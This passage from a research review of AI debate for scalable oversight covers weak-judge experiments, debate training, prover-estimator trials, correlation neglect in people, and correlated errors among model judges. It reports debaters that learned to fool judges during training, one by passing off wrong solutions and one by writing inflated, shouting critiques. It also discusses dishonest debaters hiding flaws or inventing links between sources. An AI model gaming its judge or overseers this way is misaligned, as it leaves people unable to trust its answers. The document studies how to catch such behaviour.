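| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | 1.4 (may be chance) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 (may be chance) |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 29% | 15.7 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 14.0 |

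Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings with no gain, the critic had no clear advantage, and judges tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers add a mathematics setting and report that debate helps only judges above a certain level of capability.

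Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, because the critic could point to something specific, such as an input that makes the program fail. A critic facing an obfuscated argument knows the conclusion is wrong but has nothing specific to point to. If this explanation is right, debate should help much less against obfuscated arguments, but Elasky and colleagues did not test this.

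Weak judges may do better if the debaters cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. When the models were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative format, while stronger judges did about 3% better with debate. A judge can follow an agreed chain of steps more easily than two opposing speeches, but would get no warning of an error that both models make.

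### What debaters learn from training

The original proposal was to train AI systems on debate, and training gives them time to learn what persuades a particular judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. The same model played both debaters, Alice and Bob, with different instructions. Alice solved a problem, Bob criticised her solution, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether her answer was correct.

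Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge, which approved more of her solutions even as fewer were right. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and it stayed near its peak as training continued. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

The judge ruled only on Alice's final answer, so Alice earned the same reward for a correct answer whether her argument was stable, fragile or even invalid. This suits a developer who wants correct answers, but it gave Alice no reason to make her arguments more stable unless the judge happened to find stable ones more convincing.

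Bob also learned to fool the judge. In early runs he wrote longer and longer critiques until he won almost every debate, so the researchers limited him to 150 words. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say Bob wrote in bold and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject Alice's "catastrophic" errors. They worry that the word limit may also keep him from explaining real but subtle flaws. This could matter for stability, because Bob can point out a single wrong step in 150 words but might need more to explain why nine apparently separate pieces of evidence share a flaw.

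In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper substitute for training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. The researchers then calculated what would happen if each debater submitted the best of several attempts. Each problem took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost roughly $500, so the main experiment covered only 28 problems in programming, logic puzzles and formal proofs.

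Adding a critic generally led to more accurate solutions than choosing the solution the judge liked most. Using the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made no further measurable difference, perhaps because the problems were too easy to need them. The critics also had no private space to think. They often announced and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to doubt what they said. An honest debater who searches for flaws in public can therefore look much like a dishonest one who invents them.

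The judge in these experiments can read the whole argument, so they do not reproduce the situation where obfuscation is most dangerous. Each round of the 2020 structured debates pursued only one disputed claim, so a flaw elsewhere in the argument tree could go unexamined. Arcadia Alignment plans to study protocols that reward debaters for splitting a problem into simpler subclaims.

### A trial of prover-estimator debate

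In 2025, AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, another part of the Alignment Project's agenda, noted that earlier experiments with language models had used rules close to the original debate game's. It asked researchers to test the newer protocols, in which debaters use probabilities.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used prover-estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The main claim in each debate was that a given answer was correct. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge at the leaves. Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the researchers repeated the experiment with versions of three and eight billion.

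Neither debater learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero. The prover's behavior barely changed during training. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the behaviour the rules reward and the behaviour training can teach, and argue that it is not simply a matter of scale. Their evidence does not establish this, because they also list small models, shallow trees and unreliable rulings as likely causes. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. They also trained the estimator only to match the rulings, whereas in the theoretical protocol it loses whatever the prover earns.

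The experiment provides little evidence about stability for a more basic reason. The guarantee for honest provers requires a valid combining rule and a prover that can answer every subclaim, and neither condition holds when subclaims drift away from the question. A stable argument would therefore have failed as readily as a fragile one. The researchers also did not plant hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. They recommend first making the rulings reliable and the subclaims coherent, then training the estimator alone, and only then testing deep trees with hidden flaws.

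### Experiments that could detect the problem

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving said the experiments that followed the original debate paper were "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments. He thought researchers therefore had too little reason to study the problem in detail, and said that AISI hoped to build datasets designed to make it appear.

A study can miss the effect of obfuscated arguments simply because it includes too few debates. Suppose judges are normally right in 60% of debates, but in only 50% of debates with an obfuscated argument. If one debate in ten contains such an argument, overall accuracy falls by one percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, researchers would need to compare about 38,000 of these debates with the same number free of obfuscation. If they put an obfuscated argument into every debate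 in one group, they would need only about 390 debates in each group.

Barnes wanted to know whether well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate get the right answer with very high reliability. Barnes preferred this to testing whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, which takes so many examples that each one has to be inexpensive and shallow. Irving agreed, and said this high standard set Barnes's experiments apart from some later ones. The standard is hard to meet, because judges would have to get about 300 debates right in a row to show with 95% confidence that they are wrong less than 1% of the time.

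Jacob Pfau proposed a dataset of questions about textbook proofs, which he called "proof advice". It addresses how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. The questions would stand in for research advice in general, such as which experiment to run next. Pfau did not propose a way to measure how stable the debaters' arguments are.

None of the experiments described here measured stability directly. AISI said it knew of no earlier work testing how small changes affect debate and similar protocols. Researchers could start by finding out which rule judges actually use to combine subclaims into a conclusion. Suppose an argument that a letter is authentic has five subclaims, one about the age of the paper and four about handwriting. Each can be true or false, so there are 32 possible combinations. If 20 judges each considered all 32 and said whether the letter was probably authentic, researchers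 could see from the 640 answers which errors overturn the conclusion.

The linear program would then give the argument's level as the judges understand it. If they reject the letter when the paper is too new or any two handwriting comparisons fail, the level is 3. If they reject it as soon as any subclaim fails, the level is 5. Comparing this level with the debater's stated rule would show whether a tolerance check based on that rule can be trusted.

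A second stage could test whether judges treat stable and fragile arguments differently. For each question, the researchers would prepare true and false arguments of equal length, each with nine subclaims. Some arguments would need all nine subclaims to hold, and others would need only a majority. The false arguments would have one wrong subclaim in the first kind and five in the second. Half of the judges would see the calculated stability level and half would not. The results would support the theory's account of which arguments debate can handle if judges accepted true and false arguments equally often when all nine subclaims had to hold, but could tell them apart when a majority was enough.

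The flaws would also have to be hard for the debaters to find. Before the debates, the researchers could ask each debater to pick the false subclaim in the arguments that contain only one. A debater who guessed would be right one time in nine. If the debaters did much better than that, the arguments would not be obfuscated, and good results would show only that debate works when someone can point to the mistake.

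## Experiments on whether judges notice shared sources

None of the debate experiments described above tested whether judges notice when several pieces of evidence share a source. AISI warns that people may become overconfident in a claim if an AI system supports it with many pieces of evidence that only appear independent. As with the mould tests, the stability level will not reveal this mistake.

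Psychologists and economists have studied the same mistake outside debate, and machine learning researchers have measured how often language models make the same errors.

### Counting one signal several times

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people to guess how many items were in an imaginary container and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced a separate, imprecise estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and reports from three "intermediaries", each of which averaged A's estimate with B's, C's or D's. The experimenters explained this arrangement to participants and showed them a diagram of it.

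In one round the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. People in the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover B's estimate by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12, and do the same for C and D. If they just averaged the four numbers they saw, they would get about 9.9, because A's estimate is also included in each of the other three numbers.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each guess on a scale where 0 means the person corrected fully for the overlap and 1 means the person ignored it. The table shows the median score in several versions of the experiment.

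| Version | People | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sources | 47 | 0.05 |
| Shared source | 47 | 0.68 |
| Shared source, three times the pay | 47 | 0.65 |
| Shared source, simpler task | 47 | 0.00 |
| Shared source, hint to think about the intermediaries | 46 | 0.09 |
| Shared source, advice to work out the computers' average | 47 | 0.00 |
| Shared source, people also trade on their guesses | 144 | 0.69 |

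Most people could do the arithmetic once someone told them what to calculate, but they had trouble seeing that anything needed correcting. Higher pay did not help, and scores did not improve over the ten rounds. The traders, in groups of eight, learned the true number after every round, but the shared source still pushed their market prices too high or too low.

Enke and Zimmermann found that people were much better at correcting a distortion in a single report. In another version of the experiment, the intermediaries multiplied their separate estimates by 1.5, and almost everyone adjusted for this. A judge who is good at spotting an exaggerated source may therefore still miss a shared one. This is a problem for recursive debate, where the judge usually examines one subclaim at a time.

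People varied widely around these averages. In a statistical model with two types of people, about 17% corrected almost completely for the overlap and the other 83% ignored most of it. Barnes and Christiano screened their judges with a short reasoning test, and such a test could include a task like this one.

The container task is artificial, but an earlier version of the paper by Enke and Zimmermann (2013) also reports an experiment with newspaper articles. People read about two correlated forecasts of German economic growth from different research institutes and then made their own. They again gave too little weight to the overlap.

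### One expert in four articles

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, ran five experiments with 240 people each. In the first, people read articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. Some read one article on each side. The others read four positive articles and one negative one, and the positive articles cited either four different experts or the same expert four times. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

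Citing four experts raised agreement by 15 points over the group that read one article on each side. Citing one expert four times raised it by 13 points, and the 2-point difference could easily be due to chance. People had noticed the names, since they could pick the experts out of a list afterwards.

| Experiment | Gain from four sources (points) | Gain from one source repeated four times (points) |
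|---|---|---|
| News articles about Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| Japan's economy; people recall the sources before rating | 14 | 11 |
| Japan's economy; only people who had said separate sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
| Articles about a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

The fourth row is the most striking, because these participants had just said that separate sources are more believable. But it covers only half of the participants, about 40 in each group, and a sample this small can reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. They may have discounted the repeated source by too little for the experiment to detect.

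In the last experiment, people discounted a single student's report of a bear almost completely, however many articles repeated it, so they evidently do more than count articles. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest when the truth is hard to know, as with economic forecasts. Questions in a debate would usually be of this kind, since a judge doesn't need a debate to settle something they can observe directly.

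It may also be sensible to trust an expert whom several sources quote. If four journalists each choose to quote the same economist, that economist may be unusually good. This reasoning fails in a debate if Alice chooses which articles the judge reads, because she can select four that quote her preferred economist.

### When people do discount a shared source

Later researchers asked whether people in the first experiments had understood that the experts were independent of one another. Four economists may well use the same government statistics, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

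*How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes experiments by psychologists at the University of New South Wales. People found four experts more convincing than one repeated expert when they were told explicitly that the experts had used different data and methods. The same happened in studies of 200 and 365 people who read social media posts about election polls, though their confidence did not fall all the way when every post cited the same pollster.

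The explanation in these experiments was about the separate sources, so it helped mainly by making good evidence more convincing. That would help an honest Alice who can show where her evidence came from, but a dishonest Alice could give the same explanation falsely, and the experiments did not test whether people would check it.

It also matters whether people can tell that a speaker relied on the source. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022), in *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*, showed people four posts about each of twelve claims, such as that narcissists are more politically engaged. In two experiments, with 111 and 109 people, the posts were no more persuasive when they relied on four sources than when they shared one. In a third, with 105 people, the posts' writers said they had formed their opinion after reading the study, and source independence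 had a small effect.

That effect is weak evidence. A statistical model that included independence predicted the ratings only very slightly better than one that left it out. For posts opposing a claim, a shared source seemed to persuade people more than separate sources did.

Showing people a shared source in a picture was not enough to make them discount it either. Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy, in *Social influence and informational independence* (2020), showed 200 people five cartoon residents of a town watching television. The residents then gave their opinions about who would win an election. In one case four of the five were watching the same channel, and in another only two were. This difference changed how far people moved towards the residents' view by about 1% of the distance between their own opinion and the residents', which is indistinguishable from zero.

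Sulik and colleagues were trying to explain why a 2019 study by Mercier and Miton had found the opposite. In that study, people gave less weight to three friends' opinions of a restaurant if all three mentioned that Peter had told them about it. But mentioning Peter also suggests the friends had never eaten there, so people may have discounted their opinions because they were hearsay, rather than because they shared a source.

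More repetition can make a shared source easier to notice. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed people up to ten posts on one side of a debate about genetically modified crops. After four posts, it hardly mattered whether the posts cited one expert or several. Between four and ten posts, confidence kept growing for people who saw different experts but levelled off for people who saw the same one. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, found the same pattern. The two experiments included 278 people in total.

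The researchers excluded people who misremembered which experts they had seen, so less attentive readers might do worse. Confidence also levelled off but did not fall, so the first few repetitions kept their effect, and Alice would do better to cite her expert four times than ten.

*How Convincing Is a Crowd?* reports that most of the 78 American adults it tested on 60 real claims were insensitive to whether a consensus was independent. According to Connor Desai and colleagues, only 23% consistently preferred an independent consensus.

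### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers may use language models as judges because human judges are slow and expensive. Developers may also hope that models from different companies will catch one another's errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this hope using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a collection of 71 models, each question had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, versus 33% if they had picked at random. In a collection of 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

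Random picking underestimates how often mistaken models would agree by chance, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 70% of mistaken models choose one wrong option, 20% choose another and 10% choose the third, two mistaken models choosing separately will agree 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). Part of the overlap therefore comes from the questions. But models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often than others, which the difficulty of the questions cannot explain.

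More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In one extreme case, Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related. A judge who saw two company names would have had no reason to suspect a link.

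Models sometimes appear to share an error because the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found one question on which all 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer and six more on which 36 did, and traced this kind of agreement to flaws in the test. Researchers who want to measure shared errors need to remove such questions first.

The problem persists in newer research. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, published in October 2026, found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to identify which model was right.

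Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others. Such a judge approves a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own family. For example, suppose a judge is also wrong on half of the questions that Alice gets wrong, and the two choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. The judge will then approve 30% of her wrong answers.

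Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured how similar two models are by how much more often they agreed than they would if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions by chance alone, so raw agreement is weak evidence that they are similar.

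All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Some of the higher marks are deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. But the correlation remained when the researchers controlled for accuracy, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored ten points higher than the small Qwen model on the multiple-choice version.

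These two studies measure whether a judge shares other models' mistakes, not whether it gives two reports from one source less weight than two from separate sources. A model whose mistakes differ from other models' might still count a repeated report twice. Researchers could test for this by giving models the tasks that Enke and Zimmermann gave people. Current models would probably find the container arithmetic easy, so the newspaper version, in which participants are not told that there is something to calculate, would be more informative.

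### One family of models in every role

Shared errors are most dangerous when one family of models supplies the evidence, the criticism and the judgment. Suppose the whole family learned from an outdated manual that a type of valve is safe at high pressure. Alice asks nine copies of the model to analyse a boiler, and all nine report that its valve is safe. Bob and the judge learned from the same manual, so Bob doesn't object and the judge finds the nine reports convincing. The debate ends with a false conclusion that looks well supported, even though nobody lied.

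As Irving argued, it is useful for the debaters to be similar, because Bob is then likely to know most of the flaws that Alice knows. But neither can point out a mistake that both believe, so the judge has to catch it.

It is therefore more important for the judge to differ from the debaters than for the debaters to differ from each other. Suppose that 10% of Alice's conclusions are wrong, and that Bob and the judge would each miss a fifth of her errors. If they miss errors independently, 0.4% of her conclusions will be both wrong and accepted. If they miss the same errors, the figure is 2%, even though each still misses only a fifth.

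Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones and found that the strong models improved more when the two had different strengths. A developer who trains debaters on a judge's rulings might therefore also benefit from a judge that differs from them. But another company's model may not differ much, since capable models are making increasingly similar mistakes. A person, a measurement or an original document would be more likely to reveal an error like the one about the valve.

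### Whether an opponent could point out the link

In a debate, Bob can tell the judge that Alice's sources are connected. The closest comparison is the hint in the container experiment, which told people to think carefully about what the intermediaries do and what this implies for their estimates, without explaining how to correct for it. The median score fell from 0.68 to 0.09. The average score was 0.25, compared with 0.62 in the groups without a hint, so some people still double-counted.

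People can also discount agreement between speakers when told explicitly that their opinions are not independent. Alister and colleagues describe a 1987 study by Harkins and Petty in which people learned that several speakers had not formed their opinions independently, for instance because they had sat on the same committee. These people gave the group no more weight than a single speaker.

Simply drawing attention to the sources did much less. In the third experiment by Yousif and colleagues, people had to recall the experts before giving their rating, and the repeated expert remained nearly as persuasive as four separate ones. The researchers had to remove the most extreme ratings before they saw signs that people partly discounted the repeated expert. This suggests that Bob should point out that the same name appears four times and also explain that the four articles therefore contain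 one piece of evidence.

He might do even better by showing cases where the sources failed together. Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer, in *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*, found that investors ignored the correlation between two assets when they read a description of the probabilities, but accounted for it after seeing a sample of joint outcomes. Choosing investments differs from judging arguments, but a judge might similarly learn more from seeing twenty past voyages on which two temperature loggers were wrong together than from being told the correlation.

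These results probably make Bob's task look easier than it would be. The hint was true and came from the experimenters, whom participants had no reason to distrust, and a diagram showed the link. In a debate, Alice may hide the link, deny it or offer an innocent explanation, and the judge knows that Bob wants to win. But most participants were ordinary volunteers who spent little time on each question, and trained judges with access to records might do much better.

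Bob can also invent a link. Suppose the reports of 12, 9, 10 and 0 are separate, so the right estimate is their average, 7.75, but Bob persuades the judge that the last three are averages that include the first. A judge who corrects for this will calculate "original" estimates of 6, 8 and −12, and average them with the 12 to get 3.5. This error is twice as large as the error from missing a real link. The impossible estimate of −12 might reveal Bob's lie here, but most false accusations would not produce such an obvious sign.

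None of these experiments included an opponent who might be lying. Researchers could add one to the container task by varying whether the reports share a source and whether Bob says they do. A useful opponent would move judges towards the right answer when the link is real, without moving them away from it when he has invented the link. With about 47 people in each group, as in the original experiment, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 0.3 on the scale, roughly half the effect of the hint. They could then repeat the experiment with records that the judge can consult, to find out whether judges need to check Bob's accusation or can tell from the argument alone whether it is true.
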